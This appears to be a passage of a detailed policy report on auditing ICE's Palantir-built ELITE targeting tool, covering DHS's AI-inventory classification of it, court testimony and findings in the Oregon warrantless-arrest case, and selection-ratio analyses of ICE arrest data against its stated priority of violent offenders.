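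| Override rates | Small, recent counts for one neighborhood | Past totals for a field office |
| Query logs | Recent searches with locations | Old searches with locations removed |
| Training slides | Tactics for finding or approaching people | Instructions on whom to pursue first |
| Rows for people not pursued | Details that identify someone ICE still wants | Older rows without names or places |

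ICE could object that harmless pieces of information become useful when combined. Mehta accepted a version of this argument in *Long v. ICE*, ruling that ICE could withhold how it connects to outside databases even if the public already knew that it used them. Delaying the release by a year and removing locations would address much of this objection for the logs and rows, but less of it for scoring weights that ICE still uses.

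An agency will find it hardest to justify secrecy about the priority it has already declared. If it has announced that it pursues violent offenders first, confirming that its software does the same gives those offenders no new warning. People would learn something new from disclosure mainly if the software followed a different priority, which is what auditors are trying to find out.

### Leaks, formal releases and other people's lawsuits

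Leaks are usually faster than information requests or lawsuits. 404 Media revealed ELITE in January 2026, about seven months after DHS says it became operational. Others also learned from the leaked user guide what to ask for, and Just Futures Law's suit followed. But a leak doesn't generally oblige an agency to confirm anything or to release the same document officially.

One advantage of a formal release is that its gaps are visible. The agency must search for everything requested and mark what it cut, while a leaker passes on whatever they have or choose to share. The ELITE guide, for example, shows which filters exist but not how often anyone uses them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found that in September 2026 the public still lacked information about the tool's accuracy, its users' training and the safeguards for human review.

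A formal release is also easier to authenticate than a leak, since it comes from the agency, but it can still contain errors. In 2025 the Deportation Data Project urged "extreme caution" with ICE's table of removals because an earlier version had been missing a significant number of rows. Journalists have to find independent support for a leak, as 404 Media did by comparing its material with procurement records and an ICE officer's sworn testimony. Sometimes a later formal release corroborates a leak, as when ICE's own arrest records closely matched Cato's leaked detention figures.

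Some of the most useful facts come out in lawsuits over other issues. More than 20 Democratic attorneys general sued to limit the sharing of Medicaid data with ICE, and their court filings in July 2026 revealed that ICE had improperly received data on millions of people and passed it to Palantir, according to Michigan Public's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). Courts can also make officials answer questions under oath. 404 Media got the ICE officer's account of ELITE by buying the transcript of a hearing in Oregon.

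## The government's description of ELITE and what officers said in court

The ICE officer in that transcript described ELITE as a map that helps officers decide where to look for people. DHS publicly describes it as a tool that extracts addresses from documents. The difference matters legally because federal rules require more safeguards for AI that drives decisions about people than for AI that only cleans data.

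### The AI inventory and the "principal basis" test

In 2020 President Trump ordered federal agencies to list their uses of AI, and Congress later wrote the requirement into law. Each entry in DHS's inventory covers one use, with fields for its purpose, outputs, vendor and safeguards. Three years after the order, GAO found that most agencies' lists were incomplete or inaccurate, according to *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop.

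DHS decides for itself how risky each of its uses of AI is, under rules that the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025 in memo M-25-21. The memo classes AI as "high-impact" if agencies treat its output as "a principal basis" for decisions that have a legal, material, binding or otherwise significant effect on someone's rights or safety. OMB presumes that some uses are high-impact, including some in law enforcement, but an agency can decide that a particular use doesn't fit the definition.

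DHS's entry for ELITE lists it as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". DHS argues that ELITE's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. It adds that officers check those outputs before acting and that enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation. But elsewhere in the same entry, it describes the outputs as "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses". This description is broader than address data because a lead includes a person.

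If DHS had classed ELITE as high-impact, OMB's rules would have required:

- testing before officers used it;
- an assessment of its likely impact;
- monitoring for harm;
- adequate training for users;
- a fail-safe to limit harm;
- a way for people to appeal;
- a way for users to give feedback.

OMB told agencies to stop using any high-impact AI that lacked these safeguards by April 3, 2026. The safeguards don't test whether arrests match a declared priority, but the impact assessment and the test results could have given auditors a written account of what ELITE was for and how well it worked.

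Officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to match faces and fingerprints to government records. DHS classed it as high-impact, the stricter label, and so had to report on each safeguard. In January 2026, eight months after ICE began using the app, the inventory showed that ICE hadn't finished an impact assessment or a plan for monitoring harm, and had no appeal process. ICE may have done better or worse with ELITE, but it didn't have to report on those safeguards.

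In January 2026, DHS had 51 active AI uses that it classed as high-impact and another 46 that it had exempted in the same way as ELITE. Varoon Mathur, a former AI adviser at OMB, called the classifications "jarring to see".

*DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) found that more than 80% of the safeguard fields across the whole inventory appeared to be empty. This is less damning than it sounds, because only 55 of the 238 listed uses were high-impact. If DHS had filled in every field for those and none for the others, 77% would still have been blank.

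### The July 2026 revision

DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, about three months after OMB's deadline. It had generally filled in the safeguard fields for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had happened with those tools between April and July. DHS may have had the safeguards in place and recorded them late, or kept using tools it should have shut down.

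Some entries lost information in the July version. Customs and Border Protection changed an identity tool for travelers from high-impact to exempt and deleted its earlier account of the safeguards. ICE moved a license plate tool back to "pilot" status, although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and deleted the safeguard fields, which had all read "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum safeguards if they are limited in scale and duration. Neither agency gave a reason for reclassifying its tool.

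Tom Bowman, a lawyer at the same digital rights group, also found improvements:

- DHS revised the inventory during the year instead of waiting for the next annual edition.
- It raised an airport screening tool to high-impact and described the safeguards, which Bowman called a place where the inventory "got more honest".
- It named the vendor, the risks and the precautions for a translation tool used in immigration interviews, although ICE had been using the tool for a year by then.
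- It gave a written reason for downgrading a visa database. Bowman considers this the minimum for any downgrade.

FedScoop didn't list ELITE among the changes. DHS had already given a written reason for exempting ELITE in January, which met Bowman's minimum, but that reason could still be wrong.

### The missing privacy assessment and the questions from Congress

DHS never published a privacy assessment for ELITE, which Loftus says the law requires, although the department confirms in its inventory entry that the tool involves personal information. DHS did publish an assessment for ICM, and the ACLU quotes ICE's statement in that document that users can "perform investigative research".

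ICE could argue that the ICM assessment also covers ELITE, since it bought ImmigrationOS as an addition to ICM. The public could judge that argument more easily if it knew how the systems are connected. An assessment of ELITE itself should explain which records go into the map and why, including any records of citizens.

In September 2023 the department's inspector general reported that ICE and two other DHS agencies hadn't followed privacy policies before buying and using commercial location data from phones, and made eight recommendations. Neither the inspector general nor GAO appeared to have published a review of ELITE by early December 2026.

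In April 2026, 32 members of Congress wrote to Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, and Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director. They requested a report on ELITE's purpose, data and contracts, and on how many officials were allowed to use it. They also asked whether the department had assessed its Palantir systems and, if not, whether it would commit to an audit within 90 days. They wanted a reply by April 24, but none appeared to be public by early December. A full reply would have helped auditors, though the members didn't ask in any of their 11 questions whether the leads follow ICE's priorities.

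### The arrest in Woodburn

The most detailed public account of ELITE in use comes from a lawsuit over a single arrest. On October 30, 2025, ICE officers in Woodburn, Oregon, arrested a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A and took her to a detention center in Tacoma, Washington. That same day, her lawyers filed a habeas petition, which asks a judge to decide whether a detention is lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, ICE soon released her, but the case grew into a class action over warrantless arrests.

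ICE officers discussed ELITE in public because Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered everyone involved in the arrest to testify in court. Nine government witnesses testified on December 2 and 3, 2025, and Kasubhai summarized much of their testimony in an opinion the following February. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes the opinion and the testimony in detail.

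The Portland field office had sent the team to an apartment complex based on "intelligence". In a group chat, one officer called the site "target rich", meaning that several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration "nexus". Officers sent random license plate numbers to a colleague, who looked them up in a database. They saw a man get into a white van, checked the plate, and concluded that the registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van without confirming who was driving.

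During the arrest, an officer photographed M-J-M-A and searched for her face in Mobile Fortify. The app returned a "similar person", and the officer wasn't sure if it was her. A second search returned someone else.

Biometric Update's account doesn't establish that the "intelligence" about this complex came from ELITE. Officers testified that they used the app in Oregon and that it could show areas where more potential targets lived, but the field office could have picked this complex because of a tip or an earlier arrest. Kasubhai's January 2026 discovery order might help settle this, because it required ICE to hand over documents describing the assignment and any instructions behind M-J-M-A's arrest. Those documents should include any written priority the team was given.

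The testimony also shows that Oregon officers were using the ELITE app by December 2, 2025, so its rollout began before the Minneapolis surge later that winter.

### What "immigration nexus" means

One officer compared ELITE to a version of Google Maps that plots people with an immigration nexus. The term covers far more people than ICE can deport. According to Kasubhai's opinion, it could mean little more than past contact with immigration authorities and could include people who immigrated lawfully and later became citizens.

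A woman who got a green card in 1998 and became a citizen in 2005 could therefore appear on the map, though ICE has no power to deport her. A neighborhood with many such residents might look promising to officers but contain few people they could lawfully arrest, and even fewer with a serious conviction.

The January 2026 email to officers in Minnesota required a "criminal nexus" for every target, but officers in Woodburn called a site "target rich" if vehicle owners had either a criminal or an immigration nexus. Under that standard, a man convicted of armed robbery and a man who once applied for a visa would count the same.

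Lyons told a House committee in February 2026 that "there is no database that's tracking United States citizens". He was answering a question prompted by a video in which an ICE agent threatened to add someone to a "little database", so he may have meant that ICE doesn't monitor citizens. If he meant that citizens don't appear in ICE's targeting software, his statement is hard to reconcile with the officers' court testimony.

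### How accurate the leads were

An officer testified that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". The person might not live at an address even if the app scored it at 100%.

This seems to contradict Elliston's later claim that, with Palantir's technology, ICE locates just under 80% of its targets. Both could be right if officers discard bad leads before visiting. Suppose ELITE produces 100 leads, of which only 40 have the right address. If officers check them and drop 50 wrong ones, they have 50 left to visit. If they then find everyone whose address is right, their success rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, even though most of the original leads were wrong.

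The two men may also have been talking about different periods, offices or kinds of lead. Neither statement is enough to judge the score's accuracy, because the officer gave an impression from experience rather than a count, and Elliston didn't publish the data behind his figure. But the officer was under oath and had no obvious reason to make ICE's own tool look bad.

### The order to make eight arrests a day

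In court, another officer described a verbal order to aim for eight arrests a day. A records request might never have uncovered this order, because perhaps nobody wrote it down. Nothing in the reported testimony suggests that the number depended on who was arrested.

ICE's later arrest figures suggest that eight was ambitious. The agency arrested 574 people across Oregon between February 5 and July 31, 2026, or about three a day. But the order dates from a busier time. *New Data on PNW Immigration Enforcement Reveal Powerful Surge in Late 2025* (2026), from UWCHR, a human rights center at the University of Washington, documents a sharp rise in enforcement across the Pacific Northwest from October to December 2025.

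A team with a target of eight arrests can still start with the most dangerous people it can find. But if it has made only six by mid-afternoon, it has a reason to arrest whoever is nearby. It would help to know whether supervisors asked at the end of the day how many arrests the team had made, and what happened when it fell short.

### The judge's findings

On February 4, 2026, Kasubhai barred ICE from arresting people in Oregon without a warrant unless the officer first decides that the particular person is likely to escape before the officer can get one. His order is a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues. He explained it in a longer opinion on February 27.

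Kasubhai found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove that ICE had a practice of making warrantless arrests without judging whether each person might flee. He wrote that officers were "casting dragnets" over Woodburn and similar towns because they believed farmworkers lived there. He called the officers' later claims of possible smuggling in the Woodburn case unfounded and pretextual. The Washington Times (2026) also quotes his conclusion that ICE had "intended to strike fear" in the state.

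ICE denied having any such policy or pattern. According to Courthouse News, it presented the plaintiffs' arrests as unfortunate individual cases. Its lawyers also said that Lyons had resolved the issue in a January 28 memo by telling officers to judge and record the likelihood of escape before every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what officers were doing.

The finding about farmworkers is the most important part of the opinion for an audit of priorities, because choosing towns because farmworkers live there is different from choosing people because of their crimes. But Kasubhai was deciding whether the arrests were probably lawful, and he didn't compare the people arrested with everyone ICE could have pursued. He also didn't rule on whether ICE may use ELITE.

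### The 30-day reports

Kasubhai also ordered ICE to report every 30 days on its warrantless arrests in Oregon and the circumstances of each. The plaintiffs' lawyers at Innovation Law Lab, a legal nonprofit, therefore received records regularly without requesting each one. They soon argued that ICE was leaving most of the arrests out of the reports.

ICE had listed only 13 warrantless arrests from February to early August, according to WorkersRights.News' *Judge finds ICE "routinely violated" his order against warrantless arrests in Oregon* (2026). Of the 574 people ICE arrested between February 5 and July 31, 504 were arrested in the community rather than in jails or prisons. If 13 was right, ICE had a valid warrant for about 97% of those street arrests. ICE's lawyers later said it had disclosed about 25. On November 2, 2026, Judge Kasubhai ruled that the real number was "significantly more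 than thirteen" and that ICE had routinely violated his order.

One arrest shows how a false report could mislead an audit. *Federal judge to decide if ICE violated court order over warrantless arrests* (2026), a report by Oregon's public broadcaster, OPB, describes testimony by an officer identified as J.G. In July, J.G. and a partner looked up the license plates of nearby cars from a Walmart parking lot in southern Oregon. They found a match, quickly obtained a warrant for the driver, followed the car to a lake, and arrested the driver and his passenger.

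J.G. wrote in the arrest report that he had identified the passenger by name and learned his immigration status before stopping the car. In court he admitted that he had known neither. The government's lawyer called this a mistake, but Kasubhai concluded that J.G. had "lied in an official record" to make the arrest look lawful.

An auditor who relied on the false report would also have concluded that ICE had planned to arrest the passenger. His arrest was collateral, because the officers happened to find him in the car. The driver wasn't a long-sought target either, since the officers found him by checking the cars around them.

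OPB's *‘This is sloppy work’* (2026) quotes Kasubhai's view that J.G.'s conduct "calls into question the veracity" of every such report by ICE officers in Oregon. Kasubhai also criticized reports that repeated nearly identical wording, and one that put an Oregon arrest in California. UWCHR built its dataset from the same type of report, so an auditor should be cautious about officers' accounts of how they found people, though the dates and totals may still be useful.

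Kasubhai now requires ICE to hand over unredacted warrants, arrest reports and supporting evidence for every arrest since the injunction took effect. It must also provide body-camera footage of arrests from September 1 onward. The plaintiffs' lawyers can use these records to check when officers obtained a warrant and what they knew before a stop. Kasubhai didn't hold ICE in contempt, and he declined for now to stop officers from relying on the Lyons memo.

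### The appeals

The government appealed the injunction to the Ninth Circuit in April 2026 and the class certification in July. Kasubhai refused in August to put the case on hold, according to Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. Public Citizen, which represents the plaintiffs on appeal with Innovation Law Lab, reports in *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons* that the plaintiffs asked the appeals court to dismiss the class appeal because the government hadn't sought permission to file it. The injunction appeal was still pending in November, and the injunction remained in force.

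A government win on appeal could end the reporting order without disproving the testimony. For example, the Ninth Circuit could decide that Kasubhai misread the law on class actions and not rule on how officers used ELITE.

### Can both accounts be true?

The two accounts differ on several points:

| Question | Official or company account | Testimony and court findings |
|---|---|---|
| What does ELITE produce? | Leads with addresses extracted by AI (DHS) | A map of people with an immigration nexus |
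| What is it for? | Finding specific people, such as those with final orders or serious charges (Palantir) | Also finding areas where many potential targets live |
| How good are the addresses? | Accurate enough to give officers "higher-quality leads" (DHS) | Leads "generally speaking" not accurate |
| What happens before an arrest? | Officers validate the information (DHS) | In Woodburn, officers followed a van without confirming who was driving |

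EFF argues that the testimony directly conflicts with Palantir's narrow description of the tool. It is less clear whether the testimony conflicts with DHS's inventory entry, which may describe a different part of ELITE. The only AI DHS mentions in the entry is the language models that extract addresses from criminal records. The map and filters may be ordinary software, which OMB's memo doesn't cover. If so, DHS could describe the AI correctly and still leave out the part of the app that officers find most useful.

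But ELITE's parts work together. If a man's only recent address is in a scanned warrant, he may appear on the map only because the language model extracted it. DHS drew its conclusion about ELITE as a whole, so it should have considered everything officers do with the extracted addresses.

OMB's wording also weakens DHS's case. AI is high-impact if its output is "a" principal basis for a decision, so a decision can have more than one. An officer's own checks could be one principal basis for an arrest, and the lead that sent the officer there could be another. Showing that a person reviewed the output therefore doesn't rule it out as a principal basis.

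The answer also depends on which decision the test applies to. In an operation like the one in Woodburn, somebody chooses a place, then officers choose a vehicle, and then they decide whether to arrest the people inside. ELITE might determine the place but have no role in the decision to arrest.

Software that only helps officers choose places can still greatly change a person's risk of being stopped. Suppose a town has 40 apartment complexes and a team uses ELITE's map to pick two. If officers stop one in ten adults at those two and one in 1,000 everywhere else, living in one of the two makes an adult 100 times as likely to be stopped, even though ELITE supplied only addresses and officers chose whom to stop.

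Even unreliable addresses can be good enough for finding a crowded building. Suppose the map shows 60 people in one building and 12 in another, and 40% of the addresses in each are wrong. That leaves 36 people in the first and about seven in the second, so the first still stands out. An officer could therefore distrust any single lead and still use the map this way. The method fails if the errors aren't evenly spread. For example, a building where new arrivals stay for a few weeks and then move on may have many outdated addresses.

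DHS can fairly reply that sending a team to a parking lot isn't an action against anyone, that police chose where to patrol long before they had software, and that officers still need legal grounds to arrest each person they meet. This is a good defense if officers carefully check each person, but Kasubhai found that ICE officers in Oregon often hadn't made the individual judgments the law requires.

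Both accounts of what ELITE produces can therefore be true. DHS's conclusion that the output isn't a principal basis for significant decisions is much less secure, because DHS doesn't mention the use of ELITE to choose areas or explain why that use is harmless. To defend the exemption, DHS could publish figures on how often teams went out with a list of names and how often they started from an area on the map.

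### What a few officers can show

Testimony from one operation is enough to refute a claim that ICE never uses ELITE to look for areas with many potential targets. It can't show how often ICE does so, or whether headquarters approves.

In a random sample of nine ICE officers, there would be a 37% chance that at least one used ELITE to choose areas if 5% of all officers did (1 − 0.95⁹), and a 96% chance if 30% did. Hearing about the practice from one witness is therefore consistent with either rate, and with many others. The nine government witnesses also weren't a random sample, since they came to court because of the same disputed arrest, made during a surge in a state that is only part of the area covered by one of ICE's 25 field offices.

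Other evidence makes it more likely that the practice extends beyond Oregon. The app Palantir built lets officers draw a shape on the map and select everyone inside it, and 404 Media's copy of the user guide isn't specific to one state. The order for eight arrests a day also resembles targets journalists have reported at other levels of ICE. But officers elsewhere may have the same features and rarely use them.

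Kasubhai cited several courts elsewhere that had found ICE's records unreliable or had to enforce orders against it. In Washington, D.C., Judge Howell found that DHS had violated an order similar to Kasubhai's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Says DHS Violated Order on Warrantless Immigration Arrests*. These cases suggest that problems with warrants and paperwork aren't confined to Oregon, but they don't show that officers elsewhere used ELITE to choose neighborhoods.

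The Oregon case may still produce better evidence. In September 2026, Kasubhai allowed the plaintiffs to question a government representative under oath about ICE's street operations in Oregon in October and November 2025. Unlike an officer, who can describe only personal experience, a representative has to answer for the agency. Kasubhai also ordered the government to hand over documents it had withheld as sensitive law enforcement material, and allowed questions about data missing from an officer identified as J.B.

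Much of this may stay out of public view. A November 2025 court order allows the parties to use material marked confidential only in this lawsuit. An auditor might therefore learn more from what the lawyers quote in open court than from any document the lawyers receive. Lawyers in other states could also ask ICE witnesses in their cases whether they began with a name or a place, which would show whether the practice described in Oregon occurs elsewhere.

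## Comparing arrest records with the stated priority

Unlike the testimony in Oregon, ICE's arrest records cover the whole country. The latest release went online on August 25, 2026, and runs through August 5, according to the Vera Institute's *Ten Things We Know from the Latest ICE Detention Data* (2026). Comparing these records with a stated priority is difficult because the result depends on what each row represents, how researchers define a crime and which months they compare.

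### What the records contain

ICE's arrests table has one row for each arrest, whether or not ICE then detained the person, according to the Deportation Data Project's *Data explorer (beta)*. The detentions table has a new row each time someone enters a detention center, so a person ICE transfers twice has three rows. Counting these rows as people would therefore count some detainees several times. The project combines the rows into "stays", each covering one continuous period in detention, as its *Data processing documentation* explains.

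The arrests table puts each person into one of three groups: people with a conviction, people with pending charges, and "other immigration violators", who have neither. It doesn't include the crime, but the detentions table lists a detainee's most serious conviction, so researchers have to link an arrest to a detention to tell whether the person had been convicted of a violent crime. Big Local News, a data journalism group, linked about 85% of arrests in the data running to October 2025.

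Recent releases give each person's criminal history twice, once as ICE recorded it at the arrest and once as it stood when ICE exported the data. Kocher found only modest differences between the two, which arose mostly from charges or convictions after the arrest. An auditor of targeting should use the history at arrest, since officers can't have chosen someone because of a later conviction.

The data has several known faults:

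- **Duplicates.** Big Local News removed about 5,500 rows out of 377,000. The Deportation Data Project flags two arrests of the same person within 24 hours as a likely duplicate, although a few of these may be real.
- **Missing identifiers.** About 5,500 rows have no ID, so nobody can link them to a detention or tell whether ICE arrested the same person twice.
- **Missing states.** About 60,000 rows didn't give the state, most of them from before 2025. Suppose a state had 1,000 arrests in 2024, of which 300 lack a state, and 2,000 in 2025. Arrests doubled, but the data would appear to show that they almost tripled.
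- **Uncategorized arrests.** Blair and Hausman left out a small number of arrests that they couldn't classify as custodial or street. Researchers also sort them differently. Big Local News counts arrests under the 287(g) program, which lets local police enforce immigration law, as custodial, but the program is on neither of Blair and Hausman's lists.
- **Empty labels.** The field that separates targeted from collateral arrests is blank for almost every arrest before August 2025.
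- **Warrantless arrests.** Big Local News' *ICE data overview* says it is unclear whether the table includes them. If it doesn't, it would miss many of the arrests that officers didn't plan.

Duplicates and missing identifiers each affect about 1.5% of rows, far too few to create a fourfold rise in arrests, but the missing states could badly distort a local comparison.

The project's arrest totals closely match ICE's own, although ICE says the project's data is inaccurate. Newsroom America's *ICE Sets Record With 483,200 Deportations and 491,000 Arrests* (2026) reports that DHS announced 50,208 arrests for July 2026. Kocher's *ICE’s Summer Enforcement Surge Driven by People with No Criminal History* (2026) reports 49,138 in the released records, about 2% fewer. For June the gap is about 3%. Criminal arrests might explain the gap, because they made up about 3% of ICE's official total for the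 year and the released table covers only administrative arrests. This comparison supports the number of arrests, but it can't confirm what ICE recorded about each person's criminal history.

### The April 2026 study

Blair and Hausman compared the average month in the second half of 2024, the end of the Biden administration, with January 2026, roughly the peak of enforcement at the time. They counted only arrests that led to detention.

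The last column of the table gives each group's growth in arrests divided by the growth in all arrests. A figure above 1 means the group's share of arrests rose.

| Group | Growth in arrests | Change in share of all arrests |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 4.4 times | n/a |
| Street arrests | about 11 times | 2.5 times |
| Custodial arrests | about 2 times | 0.5 times |
| No conviction | 8.7 times | 2.0 times |
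| Nonviolent conviction | about 2 times | 0.5 times |
| Violent conviction | 1.37 times | 0.3 times |

ICE therefore arrested 37% more people with violent convictions, but the share of arrested people who had one fell by more than two thirds. For example, if 10 of every 100 people arrested in 2024 had a violent conviction, then about 14 of every 440 (3%) did in January 2026.

Blair and Hausman used the FBI's definition of violent crime, which covers murder and nonnegligent manslaughter, rape, robbery and aggravated assault. They counted anyone with no charge listed in the detentions table as having no conviction, so missing entries would make that group look larger than it is.

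Counting only arrests that led to detention could also affect the result. If ICE in 2024 often arrested people with clean records and released them the same day, those arrests would be missing from the baseline, and the 8.7-fold increase would be too high. An auditor could check this by repeating the comparison with all arrests, since the three-way criminal history field doesn't require a link to a detention.

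Arrests grew nearly as much in the official annual totals as in the comparison using a peak month. ICE reported 113,430 administrative arrests in fiscal 2024 and 474,850 in fiscal 2026, a 4.2-fold increase, according to ABC News' *ICE reports record immigration arrests, deportations since Trump White House return* (2026).

Both researchers disclose that they have consulted for immigrants' rights groups, including on lawsuits against ICE policies. They also published their code, so anyone who suspects bias can change a definition and rerun the analysis.

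### Other figures, and what each one counts

The 13.9% figure for violent offenses in the internal DHS document obtained by CBS News covers homicide, robbery, sexual assault, assault, kidnapping and arson. It also includes charges as well as convictions, so it is a much broader measure than Blair and Hausman's. The document also lists nearly 30,000 people with a drunk or drugged driving charge or conviction, and 7,500 people who are accused of gang membership rather than convicted of it.

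According to CBS, the share of arrested people with a charge or conviction fell from 72% in fiscal 2024 to nearly 60%. The number of such people arrested still rose, from 223 a day to 609. The first figure is based on 72% of ICE's administrative arrests in fiscal 2024, or about 82,000 people. The second is based on the 229,000 people listed in the internal document between January 21, 2025, and January 31, 2026.

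ABC News reported that 3% of the people ICE detained between January 20, 2025, and March 11, 2026 (13,018 of 438,537) had US convictions for violent felonies, defined as homicide, sexual assault, robbery or assault. ABC also reported that this was consistent with the rate under Biden, which seems to contradict Blair and Hausman's finding that the violent share fell sharply.

The difference may come from people arrested at the border. ABC looked at everyone in ICE detention, which in 2024 included many people who had just crossed the border and had little time to acquire a US conviction. Including them would have lowered the Biden-era percentage. Blair and Hausman tried to exclude border arrests, so their comparison is better for judging whom ICE chooses to arrest inside the country.

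Kocher found that about 47% of people arrested in June 2026, and just over half in July, had neither a conviction nor a pending charge. In the first five days of August, about one in five had a conviction. As arrests surged, the number of people with charges or convictions grew by just under 20%, while the number with neither more than doubled.

In the Washington Post article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, DHS repeated that nearly 70% of people arrested had convictions or pending charges. That can't be true of July if the released records are right. It is also higher than the Post's figure of slightly over 60% for the whole period since January 2025. A percentage calculated over the whole period changes slowly, so DHS could keep citing a high one for months after most new arrests were of people with no record.

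ICE didn't break down its November 2026 totals by criminal history. Without another release of individual records, outsiders can't tell whether the trend continued after early August.

### Who is in the candidate pool?

The selection ratio (a group's share of arrests divided by its share of the candidate pool) shows whether ICE picks violent offenders more often than chance would. Neither the number of violent offenders arrested nor their share of all arrests shows this. DHS could use the number to argue that it is arresting a larger number of dangerous people than before, and a critic could use the share to argue that a typical arrest has little to do with violence.

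Nobody outside the government has a list of everyone ICE could lawfully arrest. Published figures support at least three rough estimates of how many people in the pool have a conviction:

- **5.7%, from ICE's own caseload.** ICE (2024) told Representative Tony Gonzales that 425,431 people with convictions were on its "non-detained docket" that July. This is its list of people who are in removal proceedings or have a removal order but aren't in ICE custody. Fox News put the whole docket at more than 7.4 million people.
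- **2.8%, from the unauthorized population.** The Migration Policy Institute's *Following Years of High Border Arrivals, the U.S. Unauthorized Immigrant Population* estimates that 15.8 million unauthorized immigrants lived in the country in mid-2024. ICE knew of 435,719 people with convictions, including those it was detaining. This estimate is probably too low, because ICE won't have had every convicted person on its docket.
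- **7.5%, from an older study.** The Migration Policy Institute's *Unauthorized Immigrants with Criminal Convictions* estimated that 820,000 of about 11 million unauthorized immigrants had convictions in 2012. It assumed that they had committed crimes at the same rate as other noncitizens.

Dividing Farley's figure for the share of arrested people with a conviction, 36.5%, by the three estimates gives selection ratios of about 6, 13 and 5. People with convictions were a minority of those arrested, but ICE arrested them at least five times as often as random selection would have. Even in early August 2026, when about 20% of those arrested had a conviction, the ratios were about 3.5, 7 and 2.7.

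This supports the government on one point, that ICE was not arresting people without regard to their records. But local police have already jailed many of the people with records, so ICE doesn't have to search for them. A high ratio can therefore result from police arrests.

### Does ICE favor the most serious offenders?

The docket figures in ICE's letter and the internal DHS document use the same offense categories, and both include charges as well as convictions. An auditor can therefore calculate a selection ratio for each category. Each person appears once, under their most serious offense.

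| Most serious charge or conviction | ICE arrests | People on the docket | Selection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | 2,100 | 14,944 | 2.6 |
| Robbery | 2,700 | 12,070 | 4.2 |
| Sexual assault | 5,400 | 20,061 | 5.1 |
| Dangerous drugs | 22,600 | 70,379 | 6.0 |
| Assault | 43,000 | 105,146 | 7.7 |
| All six violent categories | 54,650 | 156,562 | 6.6 |
| Any charge or conviction | 229,000 | 647,572 | 6.7 |

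In the homicide row, for example, people with a homicide charge or conviction were 0.53% of arrests (2,100 of 393,000) and 0.20% of the docket (14,944 of 7.4 million). Dividing the first share by the second, before rounding, gives 2.6.

ICE arrested people with any kind of record far more often than chance would predict, but among people with a record, it showed no extra preference for violent offenders. About 24% of the arrested people with a record had a violent offense, the same share as among people with a record on the docket. This comparison doesn't depend on the size of the whole docket, so it holds even if the 7.4 million figure is wrong. The ratio for homicide is the lowest in the table, though it should be among the highest if "worst of the worst" means prioritizing killers over shoplifters.

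ICE has a good explanation for at least part of this. "Non-detained" only means that ICE isn't holding the person, so the docket can include people serving long sentences in state prisons. Murderers are more likely than shoplifters to be in that group, and ICE can't deport them until their sentences end. An auditor would need to exclude prisoners from the count before concluding that ICE neglects people with homicide convictions.

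The dates don't match either. The docket figures are from July 2024, but the ICE arrests began six months later and include people ICE might not have known about until the police charged them. Recent police arrests for assault could therefore raise the assault ratio even if ICE didn't specifically look for people with assault convictions. The best comparison would use monthly snapshots of the docket that include each person's location.

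Policy can also change the pool. The Migration Policy Institute estimates that up to 40% of unauthorized immigrants had some temporary protection or a pending asylum claim in mid-2024, and the Trump administration has since ended many of those protections. Suppose the pool has 8 million people, of whom 480,000 (6%) have a conviction, and convicted people's share of ICE arrests is six times their share of the pool, or 36%. If the government then ends protection for 2 million people without convictions, the pool grows to 10 million and the convicted share falls to 4.8%. If officers' preference for convicted people doesn't change and the ratio stays at six, convicted people would make up only about 29% of arrests.

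### Separate ratios for the street and the jail

The records allow a rough split between street and custodial arrests. The Brennan Center's *Despite Budget Surge, ICE Fails to Make the Country Safer* (2026) gives figures for Fugitive Operations, which runs ICE's fugitive teams, and for the Criminal Alien Program (CAP), which screens people in jails and prisons.

In the first nine months of Trump's second term, 33% of the people detained through Fugitive Operations had a conviction, compared with 5.7% of people on the docket, a selection ratio of almost 6. In Biden's last year, the share was 69%, for a ratio of 12. If the pool stayed about the same, the program selected for convicted people about half as strongly under Trump. The true ratios are probably higher in both periods, because the docket includes prisoners whom a street team can't arrest.

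Of the people arrested through CAP, 43% had a conviction, about 7.5 times the share on the same docket, but that ratio mostly reflects whom the police had arrested. The right comparison would be with deportable people in jails and prisons, but there appears to be no public estimate of how many of them have convictions. If 60% did, the selection ratio would be 0.7 (43 ÷ 60), meaning ICE was choosing convicted inmates less often than it would by selecting at random.

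Neither program matches its category exactly. Fugitive Operations makes only some of ICE's street arrests, so auditors shouldn't apply its ratio to arrests at courthouses or check-ins. They could calculate better ratios by linking every street arrest to the person's record and comparing those records with the records of people on the same region's docket who weren't detained.

### Were arrests of people with criminal histories flat?

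In the same February 2026 analysis, the Brennan Center wrote that the number of people with a criminal history whom ICE arrests and detains each day was "flat or dropping". This seems to contradict Blair and Hausman, who found increases for both violent and nonviolent convictions. Yet both analyses use records that ICE gave to the Deportation Data Project.

The two analyses differ mainly in their starting point. The Brennan Center's evidence for a drop begins at a peak in the summer of 2025. ICE detained 502 people with violent convictions in the first week of June and 409 in the first week of October, a fall of 19%. Blair and Hausman start in the second half of 2024. If ICE had detained, for example, 300 such people in an average week then, the October figure would be a 36% increase from 2024, despite the fall since June.

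The Brennan Center's data also stops in mid-October 2025, three months before the January peak that Blair and Hausman used, and it has its own definition of violent crime. But these differences aren't needed to explain the disagreement. The Deportation Data Project's January *Report on First Nine Months of Immigration Enforcement Under Trump II* used the same October data and found that arrests of people without convictions had risen sevenfold.

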